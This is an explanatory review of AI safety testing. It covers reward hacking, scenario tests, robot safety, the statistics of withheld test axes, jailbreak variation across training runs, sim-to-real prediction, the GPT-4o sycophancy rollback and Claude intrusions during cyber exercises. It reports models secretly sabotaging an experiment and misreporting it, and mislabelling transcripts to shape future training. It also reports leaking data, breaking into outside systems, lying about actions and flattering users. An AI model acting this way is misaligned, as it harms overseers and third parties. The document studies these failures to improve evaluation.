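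The finding that reward hacking leads to wider misalignment has held up outside Anthropic. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced it in a simpler open-source setting and confirmed that *inoculation prompting* helps. In this method, the training instructions permit the hack so that the model does not learn to treat it as a violation. Training models beforehand on artificial documents, meant to instil a belief that would stop the misalignment from spreading, did not work. The models appeared to hold the belief when questioned, but learning to hack rewards still made them more misaligned.

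This is a warning about the document training in *Teaching Claude Why*, which uses the same basic technique. It does not directly contradict that work, because the content of the documents and the later training were different. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning in environments designed to make the model harmless. They say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

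### New tests after the old ones

Anthropic applied its new methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots. Lynch and colleagues then searched for other failures in models from six companies. They wrote new scenarios and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the people and software that the tested model interacts with. They read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to bring out interesting behaviour.

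One scenario takes place in a fictional AI laboratory that wants to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the laboratory's research agent, objected to the plan. It then replaced a key file with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, and reported the run as a success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. It intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did so, but several blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team afterwards.

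In other scenarios, a founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment from investors, and an AI company ignored a valid safety concern. Lynch and colleagues also asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. The table shows results for Claude models released after Anthropic changed its training. The first three columns give the number of runs out of 20.

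| Model | Openly interfered with the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74% |

The labelling experiment is the most convincing because Lynch and colleagues could change one sentence and nothing else. When they told Opus 4.8 that the label "compliant" would be used to discourage behaviour, its error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The correct label had not changed, so the model was choosing labels partly for their effect on future training. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%. An explicit option to decline also helped, but with the original definition some models still mislabelled up to 27% of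 cases.

Unlike in the blackmail scenario, in many of these failures, including the labelling and laboratory scenarios, the models were protecting something they treated as morally important, often with the kind of ethical reasoning that Anthropic's training encourages. Learning why blackmail is wrong does not teach a model how far it may go to stop something else that seems wrong. Anthropic's constitution favours raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action, but the models had not fully learned to apply that rule in these situations.

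These results do not establish that the new training caused the failures. Gemini, which did not have Anthropic's training, performed worst in the laboratory scenario. Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. The study also leaves out the original Claude 4 models, so we cannot calculate how much the new training improved behaviour in these scenarios, and the improvement could be large.

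The rates are rough estimates. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios by repeatedly testing certain models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the laboratory scenario, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not look for its weaknesses. An observed rate of zero in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

A score of zero can also miss related behaviour. Opus 4.5 never leaked information itself in the 20 counted runs of the safety-concern scenario. But in an earlier run, the company's systems blocked the model's email to outside auditors, and it turned to a nervous junior employee. It gave her the evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the false result, and helped her word a public question that would expose the false result. The count covers only what a model sends out itself, so it would not have included this.

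### From text to a robot's body

Controlling a robot differs from chat even more than using office software does. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded well to text descriptions of the scenarios, but were much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

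Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the model's poor understanding of its surroundings. A text description gives the model the relevant facts, whereas a robot has to find them in camera images while doing a task. The alignment training may therefore have carried over and still failed to prevent harm, because a model can't apply a rule about toddlers if it doesn't detect one. Better vision might help a great deal with this problem, while more alignment training would do little.

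Poor perception is a less convincing explanation for the false denials, because the 62 cases include only those in which the model at least suspected the truth and so could have admitted its doubts. Giving the robot's model an accurate written description of the scene along with the images would help separate the two causes, since any remaining failures would more likely reflect its choices than its perception.

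The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't show how often a household robot would fail in these ways. But they show that a model can control a robot much less safely than its good answers to written questions suggest.

Results from other groups are mixed. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated robot that had a gun and told them only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so some recent models behave well in at least one unusual physical situation.

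That restraint does not guarantee safety in other robot tasks. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) also tested Opus 5.5, along with five other models, on 92 simulated and 13 real robot tasks. The tasks included hazards that appeared partway through and malicious instructions placed where the robot would encounter them. The six models generally had high rates of harm.

Huang reduced harm in all six by adding separate checks on the task, each action and each irreversible step. Like other safety layers for robots, these checks can stop a dangerous action the main model proposes, but they may miss a hazard that is hard to see in the images.

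## How much can a few withheld axes prove?

A few withheld axes can show that a safety method works on those axes, but they provide little evidence about how many others it would fail on. Running more episodes hardly changes this. If a robot completes 2,000 trials with the camera in unfamiliar places, its developers learn a lot about moved cameras, but they have still tested only one kind of variation. The evidence for robustness in general depends mainly on how many axes were withheld, and many of the tests described so far withheld only a handful.

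### A limit from counting axes

Imagine that a tester could draw axes at random from all the kinds of variation a system might ever meet, and that the system clearly passes or fails each one. If it would fail a share q of all axes, its chance of passing k random ones is (1 − q)ᵏ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Axes tested, all passed | Upper limit on the share of failing axes |
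|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

If a system passes all three withheld axes, a team still can't rule out with 95% confidence that it would fail on 60% of all axes, because such a system would pass three random axes about 6% of the time. Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 axes without a failure. With ten axes, one failure raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

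### Why real axes are not random draws

The calculation assumes that the withheld axes were drawn at random from a complete list. No such list exists, and designers withhold axes they have thought of and know how to simulate. For example, a draw from the axes of earlier robot benchmarks could not have included mirrors, because no designer had included them. Convenient axes may be easier than average, while axes screened for difficulty are harder, so the bias can go either way. Three passes in a real test therefore don't establish even the weak limit of 63%.

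Similar axes also count for less than the formula assumes. If k axes all have a correlation of ρ with one another, then for estimating an average they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent axes. Gao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between visual axes in robot tests. At that level, four visual axes are worth about 1.1 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because their figure comes from a few models.

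Even the number k depends on how designers divide the variations. Cui and colleagues count the scene camera's orientation, position and field of view as three axes, while another team might count them as one. A robot that copes with all three would earn three passes under the first count and one under the second, on the same evidence.

A team can choose which axes to test by drawing them at random from a published list. Suppose the list has 22 axes, all absent from training, and the team can test only five. If the system passes all five, the team can be 95% confident that it would fail at most eight of the 22, because if it failed nine, the chance of drawing five that it passes would be only 4.9%. This conclusion doesn't cover axes missing from the list.

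### More episodes barely help

Most studies report an average success rate rather than a count of passes. Let p be the average success rate, s the standard deviation of the true success rates between axes, k the number of axes and n the number of episodes on each. The variance of the measured average is then approximately

s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

The left-hand term comes from which axes the team tested, and the right-hand term comes from luck in individual episodes. Running more episodes per axis shrinks only the right-hand term.

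Suppose that s = 0.15, k = 4, n = 500 and p = 0.7. The terms are 0.005625 and 0.000105, so the choice of axes accounts for 98% of the variance. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.076. With only four axes, the spread between them is poorly known, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. The margin is about ±0.24. A team that treated all 2,000 episodes as independent would report ±0.02.

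| Axes | Episodes per axis | Total episodes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.076 | ±0.24 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.075 | ±0.24 |
| 8 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.054 | ±0.13 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.035 | ±0.07 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same four axes barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 2,000 episodes over 20 axes makes it less than a third as wide.

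The uncertainty about a method's benefit depends on how much its gains vary across axes, which can be much less than success rates vary. If a moved camera is harder than dim light for both the treated and the untreated system, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difference. In LIBERO-RIG, the gains on the eight axes left out of training had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, so their average of −0.2 has an interval of about ±0.9 points, even when each axis counts as a single observation. Eight axes can therefore be enough when a method has almost the same effect on all of them.

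*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a similar problem in measuring whether language models recognise tests. The usual method compares a model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activity on ordinary prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four models of different sizes from one family, 21 pairs suggested that larger models recognise tests better and 15 suggested the opposite. Two earlier studies disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing only the wording.

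Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël also calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably such a test would rank the models if someone repeated it with other wordings and test items. The reliability was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to about 0.54. Here the wordings are like axes and the items are like episodes. Four models from one family are too few for precise figures, but the gap between the effects of adding items and adding wordings is large.

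### Test items as a sample

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than 50 years. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with an imaginary brain-imaging study in which a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". To draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, the researchers need to treat their six words as a sample and allow for the possibility that other words would have given a different result.

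In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named the failure to do this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that the standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as they should. They also found that Clark's remedy was very conservative when items differed little, so it could miss real effects.

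Testing more people doesn't solve the problem. In *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed that when everyone responds to the same items, the chance of detecting a real effect usually levels off as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the items and may be low.

The same correction has changed the result of a well-known language-model benchmark. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 school mathematics problems and makes 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Its creators reported that accuracy fell on the variants across 25 models and saw this as a sign of limited reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each original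 problem its own difficulty. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole problems with all their variants instead of single answers. Only eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the significant result for four of the eight models. The other 12 models may still have become less accurate, but 5,000 answers based on 100 problems were not enough to establish it. Agreement among many models doesn't settle the matter either, because they all answered variants of the same 100 problems and could all have gotten the same few wrong.

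*The Generalizability Crisis* (Yarkoni, 2020) extended Clark's criticism to most of psychology. Researchers routinely treat participants as a sample but rarely do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they also want to generalise over. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives and leads to sweeping claims with little connection to the statistics behind them. A claim of general robustness based on thousands of episodes but only three axes has the same weakness.

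Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, argue that careful matching or counterbalancing of items can make Clark's correction unnecessary. Running the treated and untreated systems on the same axes is a form of matching, and it removes differences in difficulty. But the method's benefit still varies from one axis to the next, which makes the gain on a new axis hard to predict.

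Lakens and colleagues (2022), in *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*, object that Yarkoni's approach requires a defined set of possible ways to measure a psychological concept, which nobody can provide. Nobody can define the full set of perturbation axes either, so this objection is a reason not to take the 63% limit literally. But if the tested axes aren't a sample from a larger set, the statistics describe only those axes, and the general claim still needs other support.

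Donkin and colleagues argue in *Observing Effects in Various Contexts Won't Give Us General Psychological Theories* (2021) that this support has to come from a theory of what stays the same across situations, and that repeating an observation in many settings can't replace one. For a robot, such a theory might be that training taught it to find the object whatever the rest of the picture looks like. The theory would predict success with new lighting and failure when the motors respond too strongly, and a tester could check both predictions.

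Wilford, Baggs and colleagues (2022), in *The Stimulus-Response Crisis*, blame psychology's habit of presenting stimuli and recording responses, and recommend perturbation experiments as a remedy. The tests of AI systems discussed here already perturb the system, but someone still has to choose the perturbations, so the sampling problem remains.

### Variation between training runs

Most studies also test a method on a single *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model from one training run. Chance affects every run, because a random seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this randomness. They pretrained three models with different seeds on each of 25 datasets. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples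 in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the team recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. The table compares pairs of models, with correlations corrected for sampling noise. The last column shows how often two attack templates whose non-refusal rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model ranked in the opposite order on the other.

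| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Correlation across prompts | Order of two attacks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 2.2% |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 26.6% |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the pretraining run than on the data. The best of 91 attack templates was still the best in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. Publishing the seed would not solve the problem, because when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, tiny differences in computation lowered the correlation to 0.844.

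Chance also affects overall scores. When Chang's team compared pairs of data collections using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the pair in the opposite order from the six-model averages. A single model's score estimated its collection's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and using three pretrained models reduced this to 1.99. The difference between two single-model scores would have a standard error of about 3.44 × √2, or 4.9 points, so a five-point advantage could easily be luck.

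Many of the same prompts still worked across runs. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained on the same data in another run. Developers should therefore treat a jailbreak found on one checkpoint as a serious risk for others, but they shouldn't assume that attacks will rank the same. The largest models in the study have only 1 billion parameters, and all come from one family, so nobody knows whether current commercial models vary as much.

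Chang and colleagues compared models rather than safety methods. If the treated and untreated models start from the same pretrained model, some of the chance variation from pretraining cancels out. But a method might still look effective because it happens to repair the weaknesses of that one pretraining run. Robot training also depends on chance. One of the two copies of VLA-Adapter collapsed, while the other worked.

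If a team trains a system m times and tests every copy on every axis, the variance of the average becomes

s²/k + u²/m + w²/(km) + p(1 − p)/(kmn)

Here u is the spread in overall performance between runs, and w measures how much the strong and weak axes change from run to run. The jailbreak results suggest that w can be large. Adding axes reduces every term except u²/m, and adding runs reduces every term except s²/k. A team therefore can't make up for testing one checkpoint by adding axes, or for testing few axes by adding runs.

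### The case for a few hard axes

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, building on Karl Popper's emphasis on trying to refute theories, argues that a claim is supported when it passes a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. On this view, a few well-chosen hard axes can provide stronger evidence than many random ones.

Passing on one hard axis can be stronger evidence of a broad skill than passing on ten easy ones. Suppose that a method has taught a robot either a broad skill or a narrow trick, and that on a hard axis a robot with the broad skill would pass 80% of the time and one with the narrow trick only 10%. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the broad skill by 8. On an easy axis, where the chances are 95% and 80%, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Ten passes on easy axes multiply them by about 5.6, even if the axes are independent.

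A pass is strong evidence of broad skill only if a robot with that skill is much more likely to pass than one relying on a narrow trick. Making the axis harder doesn't guarantee this. If the chances are 2% and 1%, almost every robot fails and the tester learns very little. A good hard axis is one that a broad skill can handle and a narrow trick can't. Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions, for example, separated two training methods that had looked equally good on ImageNet-C. A clear failure can be even more informative, because one is enough to refute the claim that a method protects against every kind of change.

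The weakness of this approach is that testers have to guess the chances. They may misunderstand what the system has learned, or overlook a narrow trick that would also pass. Cui and colleagues know their robots well but still wrongly predicted that changes to the control rate would do little harm. Severe tests also don't show what share of axes a system would fail on, which someone needs to know to estimate how often it will go wrong.

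Severe tests still seem the better choice for a team that can test only three or four axes, because even a perfect score on that many random axes would set only a very weak limit on how often the method might fail on others. The team should write down in advance which narrow explanation each axis is meant to rule out. Otherwise it can call any axis severe once its method has passed. A team that can test 20 axes could choose a few this way and pick the rest at random.

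### What to report instead of one average

Suppose a method gains 12, 9, 3 and 0 points on four withheld axes, with 500 episodes per system on each axis and success rates around 70%. The average gain is 6 points. An interval based on axes would be about ±9 points, so the average gain over other axes of this kind could well be zero. An interval based on episodes would be only about ±3 points, which would make the evidence for a general benefit look stronger than it is.

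The interval for each axis is about ±6 points, so the gains of 12 and 9 points are convincing for those two axes. A reader who sees all four results can conclude that the method helps with two kinds of variation and that its effect on a fifth is hard to predict, but can't learn either fact from the average alone. Papers should therefore give the treated and untreated scores for every axis, which also show how much room there was for improvement.

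A confidence interval should account for the kind of variation the claim covers. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara resample 40 whole tasks, keeping each task's episodes together, which is better than treating episodes as independent. Their intervals show how much the results might change with other tasks, but not with other axes, because every resample includes the same six axes. To support a claim about new axes, a team has to treat the axes as a sample too. With only four or five axes, resampling tends to make the intervals too narrow. It is safer to use the simpler calculation above, which has a multiplier of 3.18 for four axes.

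The team should report the score on the worst axis separately, especially if an attacker can choose how to approach the system. The lowest of several noisy scores is usually a little too low, so the team should run that axis again with new episodes and report the second result. Chang and colleagues avoided a similar bias by using half of each model's answers to pick the most effective prompts and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked. The worst score also tends to fall as a test adds axes, so it is unfair to compare the worst of four axes with the worst of 20.

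These tests are more informative with several training runs, because the worst axis for one run may not be the worst for the next. Sawada and Kasahara ran 10,400 episodes on each robot model but tested only one released checkpoint of each. Repeating pretraining is often too expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on a single high-end chip. A team without that budget can repeat the safety training with different seeds and apply it to several public models that other groups pretrained separately.

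A second team checking a claim of broad robustness should also change the axes. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives equivalent advice to psychologists, who often repeat an experiment with new people but the same items. It recommends using new items of a comparable kind, and often more of them, in case the original result depended on something peculiar to the original items.

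## Do results on withheld axes predict failures in deployment?

Results on withheld axes sometimes show which of two systems will fail less often in deployment, but they give little idea of how often a system will fail. Pre-release tests have also missed several serious failures because they didn't vary the relevant condition. Direct evidence is scarce because developers seldom publish both a system's scores on each axis before release and a record of its failures afterwards. Most studies instead compare one test with another.

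"Predict" can mean ranking systems correctly, forecasting their failure rates, or identifying the kinds of failure that will occur. Suppose two robots succeed in 80% and 60% of tests with a moved camera, but in 50% and 30% of tasks once customers use them. The test ranked the robots correctly but underestimated how often both would fail. If most of those failures happened on shiny tables, which the test left out, it did not identify the kind of failure either. A buyer choosing between the robots needs only the ranking. Someone deciding whether either robot is safe enough needs the failure rate, and an engineer trying to prevent an accident needs to know the kind of failure.

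### Synthetic and natural changes in images

Most of the evidence about ranking comes from image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 networks in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Others were natural and used unmodified photographs from a new source or neighbouring frames of a video.

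Networks that do well on ordinary pictures usually do well on unusual ones too, so the team first removed this effect. Let acc₁ be a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures and acc₂ its accuracy under the change. Let β(x) be the accuracy under the change that standard networks typically reach when their ordinary accuracy is x. The network's *effective robustness* is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

If a network scores 70% under a change, and standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy typically score 68%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

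Effective robustness to synthetic changes hardly predicted effective robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. The correlation for corruptions may be low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. Even the best of the more accurate networks had only 2.1 points of it on ImageNetV2. But Taori and colleagues report similar results for the other natural changes.

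Robustness to a few individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to some natural changes better than average robustness across all corruptions did. Yet training networks on brightness or blur did not make them much more robust to those natural changes. A score can therefore stop being a useful predictor once developers train for it directly.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a stronger link. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene and compared each network's score on artificially altered photographs with its score on photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

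| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | All real conditions | 0.76 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions overall. That seems too generous for particular conditions, since artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. They also did not remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. Part of the 0.76 may mean only that better networks do better in all conditions, which would explain some of the difference from the 2020 result.

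### When ordinary accuracy already gives the ranking

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under a change, a test on a withheld axis adds little to the ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Accuracy on the Line* by plotting accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on changed data for more than 3,000 trained models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They rescaled both accuracies so that a straight line would fit better.

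The line explained at least 94% of the variance in nine of the ten listed pairs of datasets, including those with satellite images from later years and pictures with artificial fog. Accuracy was usually lower on the changed data, so a high score on ordinary data did not mean a low failure rate. To forecast that rate, a tester would first have to use other models to measure the line for that particular change.

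The line also did not hold for tumour detection. Networks that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. A new hospital that compared these networks only by their accuracy on images from familiar hospitals could have chosen one that was useless on its own images.

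Later studies suggest that such cases are more common than the 2021 results imply. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the neat line can result from pooling examples that have little in common. A model can rely on a shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, and do worse on one group of pictures while its average still improves. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would make such shortcuts harmful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on changed data.

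Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good first estimate of the ranking. A withheld axis is worth testing when a shortcut that works on familiar data could fail along it.

One withheld test may also fail to predict another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how two sentences are logically related, then tested them on seven datasets left out of that training. They measured performance repeatedly during each training run and removed the part explained by accuracy on data like the training data. The remaining scores showed no consistent relationship between datasets, and scores on the same two datasets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another.

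The finished models also performed unevenly across datasets. After training on one dataset, the largest model in the OPT family scored 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task, using old models and at most 128 training examples. Their result is a reason to use several withheld tests, but it doesn't show how well such tests would rank finished products.

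### Simulated robots and real ones

The best robot policies now score too closely on ordinary tests to be ranked by them. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies in simulation. Their average success rates on the standard LIBERO tasks differed by only 1.58 percentage points. The gap between best and worst grew to 14.62 points under changes to the images, the robot or the scene, and to 31.08 points when the team reworded the instructions.

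Three of the six results met the team's strictest standard for reproducing the official set-up.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks | New lighting | New camera views | New robot starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 96.5% | 96.8% | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 94.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 94.2% | 44.7% | 72.0% |

GR00T-N1.7 beats FastWAM by about 20 points when the camera moves but loses by about 34 points when the arm starts in a new pose. To choose the better policy from these scores, a factory operator would need to know which change happens more often there. Wang and colleagues ran no hardware tests, so readers can't tell whether the differences would occur on real arms.

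Other researchers have compared simulated with real results. An influential early example is SIMPLER, by Li, Hsu and colleagues (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They built simulated copies of real robot set-ups, matched the background images and the arm's response to commands, and ran the same policies in both. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, and the simulator reproduced some of the policies' sensitivity to changes such as new lighting.

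Li, Hsu and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and a measure called *mean maximum rank violation*. A rank violation occurs when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes the largest violation involving each policy and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is the size of the violation between policies i and j, or zero if their order is correct. Lower values are better. Misordering two nearly equal policies counts as a small error, which makes sense because choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

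Suppose that three policies succeed 70%, 60% and 20% of the time on a real robot, and 50%, 55% and 10% of the time in simulation. The simulator reverses the order of the top two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. The largest violations for the three policies are therefore 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and their mean, the MMRV, is about 0.07. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.96. Both scores look excellent even though the simulator underestimates the best policy's success rate by 20 points, because neither measures whether a simulator predicts failure rates accurately.

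*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) tries to predict a robot policy's success rate under changed conditions, such as new lighting or an added object. Its system edits ordinary camera images to show the change, then bases the prediction on how unusual the edited images are for the policy. In more than 500 trials on real robots under 12 altered conditions, the predicted and measured success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average.

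A team can still use a forecast with a 19-point error to find the most harmful conditions. When Majumdar and colleagues collected new training data under conditions that the system had predicted would be difficult, the policy's performance improved two- to sevenfold. But the error is larger than most gains that safety methods have achieved on withheld axes, so this forecast couldn't replace a hardware test of such a method.

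In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind tested robot policies using Veo, a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras would show after each action. An image editor adds new objects, backgrounds or distractions to the starting scene. The team compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The simulator predicted the versions' relative performance in both ordinary and altered scenes, and which kinds of change reduced performance most.

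This is good evidence about ranking both policies and axes. It covers only changes that an image editor can draw, so it leaves out latent faults such as a badly calibrated arm. The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. This could help identify kinds of failure, though people still had to think up the scenes.

### Laboratory hardware is not deployment

A real robot in a laboratory is closer to deployment than a simulated one, but researchers still choose the tasks, reset the scene after each attempt and decide which changes to make. A high correlation between simulator and laboratory results shows that one controlled test predicts another. If neither test includes a mirror, their results can agree perfectly without revealing failures that mirrors would cause in deployment.

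To go further, researchers would need failure records from deployed robots that they could match to earlier scores on each axis. Almost no public records of this kind exist. Claude models behaved unsafely in simulated homes, for instance, but there is no comparable data from real homes.

*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 real robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including failures. These records would greatly help with comparisons between simulation and hardware. But they would come from tests that people set up, so they wouldn't show what goes wrong at a customer's site.

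Failures are better documented for driverless cars, because US regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021. These reports describe the conditions of a crash but don't include the company's earlier test results for those conditions. In one crash in San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software because it could respond wrongly after a collision.

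A test that varied rain, darkness and traffic could have ranked Cruise's software correctly against a competitor's and still missed this failure, which depended on what was under the car after a crash. Without Cruise's full test records, outsiders can't tell whether any test varied this.

### A flattering chatbot

Language models provide clearer cases because developers have sometimes explained what their tests left out. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

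In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test in its release process that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the other results.

The small trial involved real users, so it probably included many of the kinds of conversation in which the problem later appeared. But it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A test can therefore vary the right conditions and still miss a failure because it records the wrong outcome. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but their impression was too vague for OpenAI to judge how common or serious it would be.

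### Four intrusions into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find hidden text on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were switched off, as is usual in such tests.

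| Model | How it interpreted the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called the internet simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library; 15 systems installed it |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped on realising that its target was real |
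| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Assumed that outside machines belonged to the exercise | Broke into them after trying to abandon the task |

These failures did not occur in ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely. They are still informative about whether test results predict failures in deployment, because the models encountered real conditions that their testers had not intended.

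Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted targets. It identifies this gap for the incidents as a group, but the most relevant condition for Opus 4.7 was probably narrower, that a real company had the same name as the fictional target.

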